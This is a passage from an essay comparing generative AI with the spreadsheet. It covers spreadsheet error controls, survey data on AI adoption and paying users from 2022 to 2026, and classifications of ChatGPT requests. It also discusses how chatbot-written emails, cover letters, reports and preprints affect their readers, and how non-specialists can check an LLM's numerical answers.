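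Access controls take less work. The builder can lock every cell except the inputs, which prevents hardwiring, and the firm can limit who may edit the file. But the surveys that Panko cites found locked cells in half of spreadsheets or fewer, and most company controls were informal. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) cites a similar complaint, that firms rarely wrote good practice into their procedures and employees largely ignored the rules that did exist. Most of these sources predate 2008, so large banks in particular may have become stricter since.

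For the most important models, a firm could have programmers rebuild the spreadsheet as a managed system, with tests, automatic data feeds and a record of every change. In *Snobby About Excel*, introducing an essay by Dan Davies, the economist Brad DeLong describes a similar professional norm, under which people could tinker in Excel for themselves but somebody had to rebuild, check and take responsibility for anything public. The norm could fail even when reviewers spotted the problem. At JPMorgan, an internal group had noticed that the risk model ran on error-prone spreadsheets, but the bank never automated it.

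Rebuilding also brought back the explaining and waiting that people had used spreadsheets to avoid. The builders Powell and colleagues interviewed most often blamed time pressure for the poor state of their workbooks, and some complained of changing specifications. A formal project would have made both problems worse. An employee with a tight deadline would probably use a spreadsheet regardless of the policy.

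### Were the calculations worth the errors?

The fair comparison is with what people would have done without a spreadsheet, which was often to make a rough guess or not calculate at all. Suppose a correct what-if calculation improves a decision by $1,000, an invented figure, and 5% of workbooks have an error serious enough to cause a loss, which was the two auditors' impression. Averaged over all workbooks, the gains from the other 95% are $950 per workbook, so the spreadsheets are worthwhile unless a serious error costs more than $19,000 on average. An error would probably cost a small business comparing two loans much less than that, but it may cost a bank more if the bank is measuring the risk of an enormous portfolio.

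But a workbook can move from the first group to the second without anyone deciding that it should. In a 1996 survey of 256 spreadsheet builders, cited by Panko, 42% said the chief executive was the highest-ranking user of their spreadsheet's data.

Spreadsheets could have been affordable even with better testing. Panko thinks testing should take 20% to 40% of development effort. In the earlier cost comparison, testing that took 40% of the total effort would raise the manager's initial cost from $1,000 to $1,667, and the break-even point from about five variants to about nine. A manager who reran the model every month would still break even within a year, but the added cost would be too high for many one-off questions. When researchers asked spreadsheet builders whether they spent that share of their time on testing, the builders typically said that doing so would be crazy.

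## Fast adoption and the search for a central use, 2022 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website in November 2022. By August 2025, two years and nine months later, 37.4% of American workers were using generative AI for their jobs. Krueger found that the same share used a computer at work in October 1989, a little over eight years after IBM announced its personal computer in August 1981.

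In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) made the most detailed comparison of how quickly generative AI, the personal computer and the internet spread. Using their own national online surveys, they estimated that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 used generative AI by late 2024. Among workers, 27% had used it for their job in the previous week, and 10% used it every workday. Measured from each technology's first mass-market product, generative AI had spread at work about as fast as the PC, and faster overall than either the PC or the internet.

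Newer results from the same researchers, on Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, show a much wider gap at work. Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the PC took. The gap was probably narrower at first because the government's 1984 survey included people at mainframe terminals, so 24.6% of workers already counted as computer users three years after IBM announced its PC. That share then took five years to rise by another 13 points.

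The table combines the tracker's figures for August 2026 with earlier figures from the same surveys. Quality Digest reported the figures for 2024 and 2025, and *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported those for May 2026.

| | August 2024 | August 2025 | May 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use it for any purpose | 44.6% | 54.6% | – | 60.8% |
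| Workers who use it for work | 33.3% | 37.4% | 45.2% | 40.5% |
| Share of all work hours spent using it | – | – | 6.3% | 5.3% |

Work use fell by almost five points between May and August 2026. Summer holidays may explain some of the fall, as may small differences in who answered the online survey each time. Work use grew by 4.1 points in the year to August 2025 and by 3.1 points in the following year. Use outside work grew much faster in the first of those years, from 36.0% to 48.7%.

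Bick, Blandin and Deming found that early use at work varied by education and occupation in very similar ways for generative AI and the PC. In the European Union in 2025, 49.0% of people with a high level of education used generative AI, compared with 22.3% of those with a low level, according to *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's* (2026).

### What counts as use

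The tracker's main figures count anyone who uses the technology at all, but other surveys use different definitions of a user. *New CCIA Study Finds Three in Four Americans Have Used Generative AI* (Wham, 2026) describes a technology industry association's study, which counted everyone who had ever used it. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports on a study by Gallup and two other organisations that counted weekly users.

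Some surveys ask businesses rather than individuals. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives the share of American businesses using AI, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights similar answers by each business's number of employees. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

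| Source | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wham | US adults | Has ever used generative AI | 75% |
| Harvard University | US adults aged 18 to 64 | Uses it for any purpose | 60.8% |
| Harvard University | US workers aged 18 to 64 | Uses it for work | 40.5% |
| Chalfant | US employees | Uses AI at least weekly | 28% |
| Census Bureau | US businesses | Uses AI in any business function | 17–20% |
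| *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | US businesses, weighted by employees | Uses AI in a business function | 32% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Firms in four countries | Actively uses AI | 69% |

The definition of AI use can change even within a single survey. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services" (Federal Reserve, 2026). Since then it has asked about use in any business function. A bakery that used ChatGPT only to answer emails could have said no to the old question and yes to the new one.

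*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 18% of American firms and 41% of workers used AI at the end of 2025. Most of the gap arises because the figure for firms counts one with five employees as much as one with 5,000. Weighting firms by number of employees raises their share to 32%. If the surveys covered the same workforce, at least 9% of workers would still be using AI at firms that reported no use of it. The surveys don't match that well, and a manager might reasonably ignore one employee's occasional question to a chatbot, but some unofficial use seems likely. Data-processing managers in the 1980s similarly often did not know where their organisation's personal computers were.

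Whether a survey asks workers or firms can change which region appears to use AI more. *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points out that surveys of workers find more AI use in the United States than in Europe, while surveys of firms find the opposite.

Estimates of daily use also vary widely. Wham reports that 30% of American adults use generative AI every day. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% used it in May 2026, but only a quarter of those users did so daily, which would be about 16% overall. Nearly 90% of users used it every week.

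Time spent using generative AI is probably a better guide to how much people rely on it. In August 2026, American workers spent 5.3% of all work hours using it. The 40.5% of workers who used it therefore averaged about 13% of their work time, or five hours in a forty-hour week. The executives that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed averaged only 1.5 hours a week.

### Free to try

An Apple II that could run VisiCalc, with a disk drive, printer and monitor, had a list price of $2,875 in 1979. That is about $12,000 in 2024 dollars, according to the technology analyst Benedict Evans in *Looking for AI use-cases*. Buyers also had to find a shop and learn to use the machine, and in a large company they might have needed approval.

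Generative AI spread quickly partly because people had spent the previous forty years buying computers and connecting them to the internet. Most people who wanted to try ChatGPT in 2022 already owned a suitable computer or phone, and the service was free. OpenAI could also improve it for everyone at once, without shipping disks.

This makes fast adoption weaker evidence of value than it would be for a PC. Most people who spent thousands of dollars on a computer in 1980 had some use in mind. People could sign up for a chatbot first and look for a use later. A survey of how many people have ever tried one will include those who never found a use.

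### Who pays

At a briefing in early December 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers. Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, calculates that roughly one in twelve of its 1.2 billion or so weekly users was paying. In February the company had reported more than 50 million, but that figure covered only individual subscribers. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* gives a further 9 million paying business users for that month. With these added to the February total, the number of paying users probably grew by about 70% in nine months instead of doubling.

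American card data point to a similar share. *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps* (Moore, 2026), published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, reports that 4.5% of US consumers had a personal paid subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August 2026. Nearly half of consumers reported using AI, so about one user in eleven paid. The top 10% of spenders accounted for roughly half of all spending, and they disproportionately bought tools for coding, productivity and creative work.

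Figures for business spending are harder to find. Anthropic, which makes Claude, filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before a planned public share sale. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It had therefore used only about $10 billion of its investors' money, and customers had presumably paid for most of its other spending. Those customers include individuals as well as businesses, and growth slowed in the third quarter. Anthropic has also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, far more than its present cash would cover.

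### Obvious to accountants, but not to lawyers

Evans published his essay in April 2024, after experimenting with chatbots for about 18 months. He argued that accountants who saw VisiCalc were ready to buy it because it did a week of their work in an afternoon. A lawyer might have found it just as impressive but had no reason to buy it. Lawyers needed word processors and graphic designers needed programs such as Photoshop, which came later.

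Evans put himself in the lawyer's position. The one big use that had taken off in 2023 was writing code, which he didn't do. He didn't need help with brainstorming or first drafts either. When he did have a suitable task, finding how many elevator operators the United States had employed over the years, the chatbot could not do it. He typed the numbers in by hand from old statistical yearbooks.

He thought unreliable answers were the lesser problem, since the models were improving. The harder problem was that users have to notice that a task takes them a lot of time and realise that a tool could do it for them. Bricklin had done this for accountants, then written the program and shown people why they needed it. Generative AI might make the programming much easier, but somebody would still have to come up with the idea and explain the need for it.

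Evans therefore expected thousands of dedicated products, each using an LLM and guiding the user through one problem on screen. Companies had already bought hundreds of specialised programs for jobs they could in principle have done in Excel. In a July 2024 passage that Willison quotes, Evans said that a chatbot "looks like product, but it isn't."

Since then, many more people have found some use for chatbots. The share of American adults using generative AI rose from 44.6% four months after the essay to 60.8% two years later. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's users have come to use it more often and for more kinds of task. OpenAI has an interest in this result, but the finding is what one would expect if people discover uses as they go along.

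Among consumers, general chatbots have also held up better against specialised products than Evans's argument would suggest. ChatGPT still led Moore's October 2026 ranking, which had only 11 new entrants, the fewest in any of its seven editions. But Evans's comparison with Excel best fits the software that companies buy, and popularity with consumers is weak evidence of what companies choose.

### Davies's test

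In the spring of 2025, Dan Davies, who writes about finance and economics, set a stricter test by comparing AI with the internet boom (quoted in Grady, 2025, *Some good and different thoughts about where LLMs are going*). He said that a lot of people were selling picks and shovels for LLMs, "but nobody seems to be mining gold." At the same stage of the internet boom, counting from 1994, Amazon and eBay were already running and there were many big, clearly useful businesses built on the web.

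He saw no killer application, which he defined as something people and businesses would make a big capital investment just to use. The closest was software that helped programmers write code. But he pointed out that making individual programmers faster had often failed to get commercial products finished sooner, and that earlier programming languages had brought gains just as large.

VisiCalc passes this test because its customers had to buy a computer. Customers of an AI company pay by the month or by usage, and the company or its suppliers build the data centres. Taken literally, the test would exclude almost any online service, however useful. A better test is whether customers spend a lot of money, or change how they work, to use the product.

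By late 2026 some clearly did, as Anthropic's finances and the heavy spending on coding tools are hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody was mining gold. Davies had already changed his mind by February 2026, in the essay about Excel that DeLong introduced, because people he knew were paying for LLM coding tools and using them to make their own applications.

His doubt about whether this makes businesses more productive has held up better. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The survey came out in February 2026, too early to cover most of that year's coding tools. The same executives expected AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years.

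### How big was the spreadsheet?

In *Spreadsheet, Not Skynet* (June 2025), DeLong argued that LLMs would have roughly the impact of the spreadsheet and far less than that of the microprocessor. He expected a minimal effect on measured GDP in the short and medium run. He thought it was crazy that the analyst Ben Thompson had treated an effect like the microprocessor's as the modest outcome, with superintelligence as the alternative.

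DeLong reasoned that a prompt is almost never in the training data, so an LLM has to pick the next word by a kind of averaging over what followed similar passages. He concluded that LLMs would be good at jobs with many close examples, such as summaries, standard documents, translation and short pieces of code. He didn't think they would become complex enough to do much more, although he admitted that they already did some things much better than he intuitively expected.

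A reader replied that a model could not predict text this well without having learned a compact map of the things the text describes, which would let it do more than imitate. The objection looks stronger now. DeLong was writing about "code snippets", but within eight months Davies's friends were building whole applications.

The claim about size is harder to judge because nobody has measured the spreadsheet's effect on the economy, but time savings allow a rough comparison. In August 2026, American workers' own estimates implied that generative AI was saving 2.1% of all work hours. In 1997, about 16% of workers used spreadsheets. To match that saving, they would have had to save an average of 13% of their working time, or more than five hours a week each. That is possible for an accountant like Don Jackson, but it seems high for the average user.

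If workers had turned all of those savings into extra output, generative AI would have added more than half a percentage point a year to productivity growth since ChatGPT's release, which is well above minimal. But people may overestimate the time they save, and they may not use it to produce more. The executives' answers suggest that at least one of these is happening.

### Harford on jobs and skills

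In his BBC article, written before ChatGPT existed, the *Financial Times* columnist Tim Harford argued that technology rarely takes over a whole job. It removes the parts that are easy to automate and leaves people to adapt to the rest. This can make their work better, as when the spreadsheet removed the most boring parts of accountancy, or worse, as when warehouse workers were given an earpiece that tells them exactly what to pick up next and lost the last interesting part of their job.

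Harford applied the comparison to generative AI in a February 2024 essay for the *Financial Times*, summarised in Office Watch's *Spreadsheets are a warning about the future of AI*, as a warning about skill. Accountants had developed careful ways of checking for errors over centuries, but spreadsheets let people who had never learned these methods do the same calculations. Biologists, for example, typed in the names of genes and Excel turned them into dates. Harford called the parallel with generative AI "alarmingly on the nose" in a passage quoted in ArnoldIT's *Is AI Another VisiCalc Moment?* (2024).

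The early evidence on jobs is roughly what Harford would have predicted. Most executives had seen no change in employment at their firms by early 2026, and they expected a cut of only 0.7% over the next three years. Their employees expected a rise of 0.5%. Neither group has a record of forecasting the effects of this technology, and job counts would not show changes in the work itself, which are Harford's main concern.

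The warning about skill may apply even more strongly to chatbots. An expert can trace a wrong number in a spreadsheet back to a formula, but a paragraph of text often has nothing comparable to inspect. DeLong advised against using LLMs for a task unless one can immediately tell when the output is made up. Another of his readers said Adobe's Acrobat had offered to summarise a draft paper of less than eight pages. The summary was mostly good but got one key idea wrong, which the reader noticed only because he or she had written the paper. Anyone else would have had to read the paper to check the summary, which was meant to save them from reading it.

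### Many small uses

All of these arguments are about finding one important use, or compare AI with a product that had one. Work surveys suggest that generative AI has spread without one. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers which of their tasks they used it for, and called adoption "widespread but shallow". Equitable Growth's article on the same research, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, reports that in 40% of occupations, more than half of workers used it. But fewer than 3% of individual tasks had adoption that high, and no task had adoption above 70%. Even in occupations where nearly everyone used AI, workers used it for different parts of the job.

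Differences in price can explain why the computer needed a killer application and the chatbot did not. In today's money, a $12,000 computer that lasts three years costs $4,000 a year. If its user's time is worth $50 an hour, it has to save 80 hours a year to pay for itself. Jackson could have saved that much on about five of his twenty-hour jobs a year. Someone who saved ten minutes at a time would have had to use the computer 480 times a year, or about twice every working day.

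At an assumed $20 a month, a chatbot subscription pays for itself if it saves the user ten minutes 29 times a year. A free account is worth using whenever it saves more time than the user spends asking the question and checking the answer. A product like this can spread through thousands of minor uses, none of which would have persuaded anybody to buy a computer.

Small uses are less likely to change how a firm works. The factory redesigns that made electric motors worthwhile required everybody to change together. It is hard to reorganise a department around a tool when one employee uses it to reword emails, another uses it to look things up and a third ignores it. The survey found that use varied this way even among people doing very similar work. Some people may have missed a use that would help them, as Evans feared, and others may have tried it and found the answers not good enough.

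The companies that sell AI may also need a bigger use for it than their users do. Most of their users pay nothing, and Moore notes that essentially all consumer AI revenue comes from subscriptions and usage charges, with very little from advertising. Someone who saves ten minutes now and then has little reason to pay much. For a company that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, a use that a minority will pay a lot for could matter more than another hundred million occasional users. Coding is the clearest example of such a use so far.

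## Who uses what chatbots produce, 2022 to 2026

One objection to comparing LLMs with spreadsheets is that most LLM output is useful only once somebody else reads it. People write emails, school essays, job applications and status reports to get a reply, a grade, an interview or approval. A chatbot saves the writer time, but the reader has as much to read as before, and possibly more, because long documents are now as easy to produce as short ones. Many of these texts also serve as evidence about the writer. A teacher sets an essay on the causes of the First World War so that the student learns something and the teacher can see whether that has happened. If a chatbot writes the essay, the teacher can't use it to judge what the student has learned. Adding up the hours that writers save will therefore overstate the benefit, because readers lose some of what writers gain.

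This objection would hold even with better models, because a more persuasive cover letter helps the first applicant who has one but stops helping once every applicant has one.

The objection does not apply equally to all writing. A customer who wants to know how to return a faulty kettle cares whether the email is correct, not how long somebody took to write it. The objection applies best where readers want to learn about the writer or have to check the text themselves. A blog post, *Some initial thoughts on LLMs* (2025), points out that someone who uses an LLM to write for experts often can't tell what is wrong with the text, but the experts can. It also suggests that LLM text spread so easily on LinkedIn and in work emails because both need a lot of standard phrases that shouldn't attract attention.

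### Talking to a pillow

The same post quotes a very different account of chatbots by Dan Davies, from January 2025. He thought people were using them for what used to be called "talking to a pillow". Explaining a problem to someone helps a person think about it, and a chatbot gives enough of an illusion of conversation to keep them explaining. Davies said this should have been obvious to anyone who knew the history of ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that turned people's statements back into questions. Some of them confided in it. He didn't know how revolutionary chatbots would be in this role, but thought a machine that never gets bored of listening could help a lot of people.

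If Davies is right, the person typing gets all the benefit and can throw the replies away. In this respect a chatbot is closer to a spreadsheet than to an email. Laura, the accountant who prepared her company's annual budget, also learned things by having to check whether every month made sense. But she could also find out from the spreadsheet that she was wrong, because the arithmetic came out the same whatever she hoped for. It is less clear that people will find out they are wrong from an illusion of conversation.

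### What people ask ChatGPT for

The most detailed early evidence comes from Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, in *How People Use ChatGPT*, which appeared in September 2025. Several of them worked at OpenAI, which gave them access to its records. An LLM classified each message, with up to ten earlier messages as context, so that no person had to read it. The main shares were:

| Type of request | Share of messages |
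|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% |
| – including tutoring or teaching | 10.2% |
| Writing | 28.1% |
| – including editing or criticising text the user supplied | 10.6% |
| – including translation | 4.5% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% |
| Mathematical calculation | about 3% |
| Data analysis | under 1% |

The last two figures come from eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Calculation and data analysis, the closest equivalents to spreadsheet work, together made up less than 4% of messages.

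Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted. "Asking" (seeking information or advice) accounted for 49% of messages, "doing" (having ChatGPT perform a task, such as producing a finished text) for 40%, and "expressing" (neither) for 11%. Asking grew faster, and reached about 52% by mid-2025.

At work, by contrast, 56% of messages were classed as "doing" and about 40% were about writing. About 35% were both, meaning that the user wanted ChatGPT to produce or change a text. Among managers, who had been some of the spreadsheet's first customers, 52% of work messages were about writing, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a summary by the United Nations University. The objection therefore describes office work much better than it describes chatbot use in general. Work accounted for only about 27% of messages by mid-2025, so requests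 to produce or change a text at work were roughly a tenth of the total.

More than half of the writing requests were to edit or translate text the user already had. An employee who writes a report and asks ChatGPT to fix the grammar has still done the thinking, and readers can still learn something about the employee from the report. A student's request for a whole essay also counts as writing, though the student may not have done the thinking.

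Students don't always want the whole essay, either. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) examined undergraduates' conversations and found that the most common kind of message was an attempt to understand something, such as a term or a theory, rather than to get something to hand in. (Of course, a student may ask for an explanation first and an essay afterwards.)

### Less writing, more advice

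OpenAI has continued the series, with the same instructions to the classifier and a sample that now covers a million messages a month. The new figures don't line up exactly with the 2025 study, because OpenAI revised the earlier months when it enlarged the sample. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, went through the data for the marketing news site PPC Land:

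| | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Writing was the largest category in 2024 and has since fallen to about one message in five. This seems to count against the view that people mostly use chatbots to write to each other, but the share of messages similar to spreadsheet work fell even faster.

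People seem to be writing more with ChatGPT than they used to, even though writing's share of messages has fallen. For people who receive chatbot-written emails, the number of writing requests matters more than the share. Between June 2024 and June 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, work messages grew 3.4-fold and other messages 8-fold. The two groups were about equal at the start, so the total grew more than fivefold. Writing fell from 34% to 24% of this larger total, which implies that the number of writing requests roughly quadrupled.

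The data also miss a lot of work because they cover only the plans that individuals usually manage themselves. They leave out company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which writes, runs and corrects programs from instructions in ordinary language. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) says the data probably understate business and technical use. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that within OpenAI Codex has largely replaced business use of ChatGPT. If other heavy users have moved in the same way, some of the decline in programming and data analysis comes from people switching products.

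Even within the consumer data, the share of requests unrelated to work varies by subscription. About three-quarters of requests on the free plan and 57.6% on the cheap Go plan had nothing to do with work, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*. Growth in the number of free users will therefore raise the non-work share even if nobody changes how they use ChatGPT. In the 2025 study, however, more than two-thirds of the growth in non-work messages came from changes among people who had signed up at about the same time, so the arrival of new users can't be the main explanation.

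OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) offers a somewhat different interpretation, that AI is moving from something people ask to something they put to work. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as elsewhere. This compares two settings and doesn't show a change over time. Because the share of messages that are for work is falling, the overall mix could easily be shifting from doing to asking.

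OpenAI also matches work requests to a standard American list of job activities. According to Rijo (2026), in *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 21.6% of US work requests in the first quarter of 2026 were for making decisions and solving problems, 15.6% for thinking creatively, and 11.8% for writing up or recording information. Requests for advice rose from 5.5% to 9.0% over a year. Chatterji and colleagues had already concluded that ChatGPT provides economic value by helping people make decisions.

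These figures fit Davies's pillow quite well, because somebody talking through a problem would probably be counted under decisions, creative thinking or advice. The "Expressing" category would miss them because it excludes anyone who asks for information. The records therefore can't show how common thinking aloud is.

Use of Claude also moved away from work, though less. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations on its website rose from 35% to 42% of the total, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). Work barely changed, from 46% to 45% (The Decoder, *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*). Anthropic attributes some of the fall in coursework to winter holidays, and says new sign-ups brought in more casual users. Coding was also moving off the website, so Claude's records have much the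 same gap as ChatGPT's.

### Nobody records the reader

All of these studies classify what the user asked for, not who used the result. The instructions that OpenAI gives its classifier include examples of asking and doing, and it is easy to think of a user who wants each one for themselves and another who wants it for someone else:

| Request | Label | Used by the person asking | Used by someone else |
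|---|---|---|---|
| How to create a budget for this quarter | Asking | A shop owner decides how much stock to buy | An employee asks the boss for money |
| A report on the uses of ChatGPT | Doing | A manager reads it before buying a subscription | A consultant sends it to a client |
| Companies, people and dates from a text, as a data file | Doing | A researcher sorts them | An assistant passes them to a lawyer |

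In a few cases, the intended reader is clear from the request. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same title as the earlier one, found that drafting a résumé was mostly "doing", and résumés are written for other people to read. For most requests, though, a classifier would have to guess the reader. In June 2026 Anthropic added a label for what each conversation produced, as described in its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026). The label helps to separate documents from answers, but it doesn't show whether the user kept a document or sent it to someone else.

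About 35% of ChatGPT's work messages in the 2025 study were requests to produce or change a text. If all of those requests, and no others, were for another reader, then 35% is a rough estimate of the share of work messages that were for other people. The true share could be lower, because users surely kept some of the texts as notes, or higher, perhaps by a lot, because people also ask for facts and advice to put into reports.

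In 1991 Casey and Kveene asked computer users directly, and most said that somebody else used their results. Using a chatbot to produce work for other people would therefore continue an existing office practice, and the more important question is how the chatbot's output affects the people who read it.

### Does it save time on email?

Email seems to be the clearest case of writing for other people, and it is one of the few uses with a large field experiment. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) studied 7,137 workers at large firms. A randomly selected half got Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into the programs they already used for email, documents and meetings. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft, but random selection makes the comparison much harder to bias than a customer survey.

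Over six months, workers who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% drop. Across everyone who got access, whether or not they used it, the average drop was 1.3 hours. They also finished documents moderately faster, but their time in meetings did not change significantly. The researchers think this is because people can change how they handle their own email, while shortening meetings requires other people to agree.

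This counts against the simplest version of the objection, because time on email includes reading it. In an earlier analysis of the experiment, covering more than 6,000 workers, people who used the tool spent half an hour less each week reading email. Someone who reads a summary of a long thread gets an answer for their own use, even though every message in the thread was for somebody else.

However, the experiment could have missed extra time spent reading emails. Suppose people with Copilot sent longer emails to everyone in the firm. Colleagues with and without Copilot would both have more to read, so comparing the two groups would not show the extra time. To measure it, a researcher would have to give the tool to everybody in some firms or departments and nobody in others. The result also doesn't show whether the emails were any good.

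### Cover letters that no longer help employers choose

A cover letter gives the employer facts about the applicant. If it responds closely to the job advertisement, it also shows that the applicant made an effort. Economists call this evidence of effort a signal. It works only if good applicants are more likely than bad ones to send it, usually because writing such a letter is easier for them or more likely to get them hired.

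In an invented example, 100 people apply for a job that 20 of them would do well. Fifteen of the good applicants and 20 of the other 80 write a carefully tailored letter. An employer who picks at random from those 35 letters has a 15/35, or 43%, chance of getting a good worker. If an LLM lets all 100 applicants send an equally tailored letter, the chance falls to 20%. The letters may all be better written than before, but they no longer help the employer choose, and there are 100 to read instead of 35.

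Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied job applications on Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. They used an LLM to measure how closely each application matched the job advertisement. Employers were willing to pay considerably more for workers with more tailored applications before LLMs became available, but not afterwards.

They then built a model of this market to estimate what would happen if written applications carried no information about ability. In this simulated extreme case, the most able fifth of workers were hired 19% less often than before LLMs, and the least able fifth 14% more often. Employers elsewhere may also have better substitutes for written applications, such as interviews, references or a trial task. But the change in what employers would pay for is close to what the objection predicts, and it is the best evidence for the objection.

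In the spring 2025 essay that Grady quotes, Davies pointed out that the early Web became more valuable as more people joined, because its users also made things for one another, and that chatbots lacked this effect. With cover letters, the effect is reversed, because each additional applicant who uses a chatbot makes everyone else's tailored letter less convincing, including letters people wrote themselves. By contrast, a spreadsheet calculation of whether a loan is affordable is just as useful if the neighbours have spreadsheets too.

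The effect should be much smaller when readers want the information itself. If a warehouse manager sends head office a list of missing stock, head office needs the list to be correct, and it doesn't matter how hard the manager worked on the wording.

### Reports that colleagues have to repair

Inside a company, a bad text can take more time from its readers than it saved its writer. Suppose a report used to take an hour to write, and five colleagues each spent ten minutes reading it. With a chatbot, the author writes it in ten minutes and saves 50. If the report is now twice as long and takes each colleague twenty minutes to read, the five of them lose the 50 minutes the author saved. With ten readers, the company loses a net 50 minutes per report, although the author can truthfully say that AI saves time. These numbers are invented, but they show why a survey of authors can't settle whether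 AI saves a company time.

Writing about software in the essay that DeLong introduced, Davies recalled a saying that producing things faster doesn't raise output, and may even reduce it, if they then have to wait at a bottleneck. For documents, the bottleneck is often the person who has to read and approve them.

The best-known attempt to measure this burden is a 2025 survey by BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab, published in *Harvard Business Review* as *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*. "Workslop" is the article's term for AI-generated work that looks good but lacks the substance to move a task forward. Of 1,150 full-time American employees, 40% said they had received some in the previous month. They estimated that each case took just under two hours to deal with, on average. From this and the employees' salaries, the researchers estimated a cost of $186 a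 month per affected employee, or more than $9 million a year for a company with 10,000 employees.

About 4,100 affected employees at $186 a month each comes to $9.1 million a year, but those two inputs are much less certain than the multiplication. Recipients had to remember how long each case took and judge whether a colleague had used AI, and they may have blamed AI for work that was simply bad. The survey did not compare these cases with the bad reports colleagues sent one another before ChatGPT, and it did not subtract the time that good AI-assisted work had saved. BetterUp, which sponsored the research, sells coaching and training to employers, so it benefits if they think they have this problem. The survey is decent evidence that many employees are annoyed by what they receive, but the $9 million is not an estimate of AI's net cost.

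Employees often can't refuse to deal with what colleagues send them. If a manager sends a confused plan, somebody has to find out what it means before acting on it. Answering questions takes up the author's time too, so careless colleagues might learn to check their drafts, at least if people complain to them. A job applicant or a stranger sending an unsolicited proposal has less to lose by being careless.

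### Two papers a month

arXiv is a website where researchers post papers, usually before a journal has reviewed them. On October 1, 2026, it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, called the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and the moderators who check papers before they appear were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

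Submissions rose again in October, to 42,152, Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*. But October has one more day than September, and submissions per day rose only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360, whereas doubling in two years means growth of about 3% a month. The cap may therefore have slowed the growth a little, but one month is far too short to tell, especially as submissions also vary with the academic year.

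AI helps researchers do more research as well as write more about it, so the extra papers aren't obviously a bad thing, and some are presumably worth reading. Somebody has to find out which ones, though. When bad writing was a reasonable sign of bad work, a moderator could reject a badly written paper quickly, but a fluent paper needs a closer look.

A limit per person avoids that judgement. It treats a careful researcher with three good papers the same as someone with three hurried ones, and co-authors can get around it by taking turns to submit. But moderators can apply it without reading anything, which is presumably much of its appeal when they have twice as many submissions to handle and no more time.

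## Non-specialists analysing data with language models, 2023 to 2026

People can now ask an LLM questions about numbers in ordinary language, without writing a formula or finding a programmer. Some forms of answer are more useful than others because they are much easier to check and reuse.

### Four ways to answer

In the three-year forecast used earlier, sales start at 100,000, variable costs are 60% of sales, and fixed costs are 25,000 a year. Suppose the manager asks an LLM for the third-year profit if sales grow by 12% a year. The correct answer is 25,176.

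The LLM's reply can be a single sentence containing a figure. If the LLM applied the 12% growth once too often, starting in the first year, the figure would be 31,197, which looks as believable as the correct figure. If the reply includes working, the manager can follow it with a calculator, but otherwise the only real check is to redo the whole calculation. A new growth rate needs a new reply, which the manager also has to check from the beginning.

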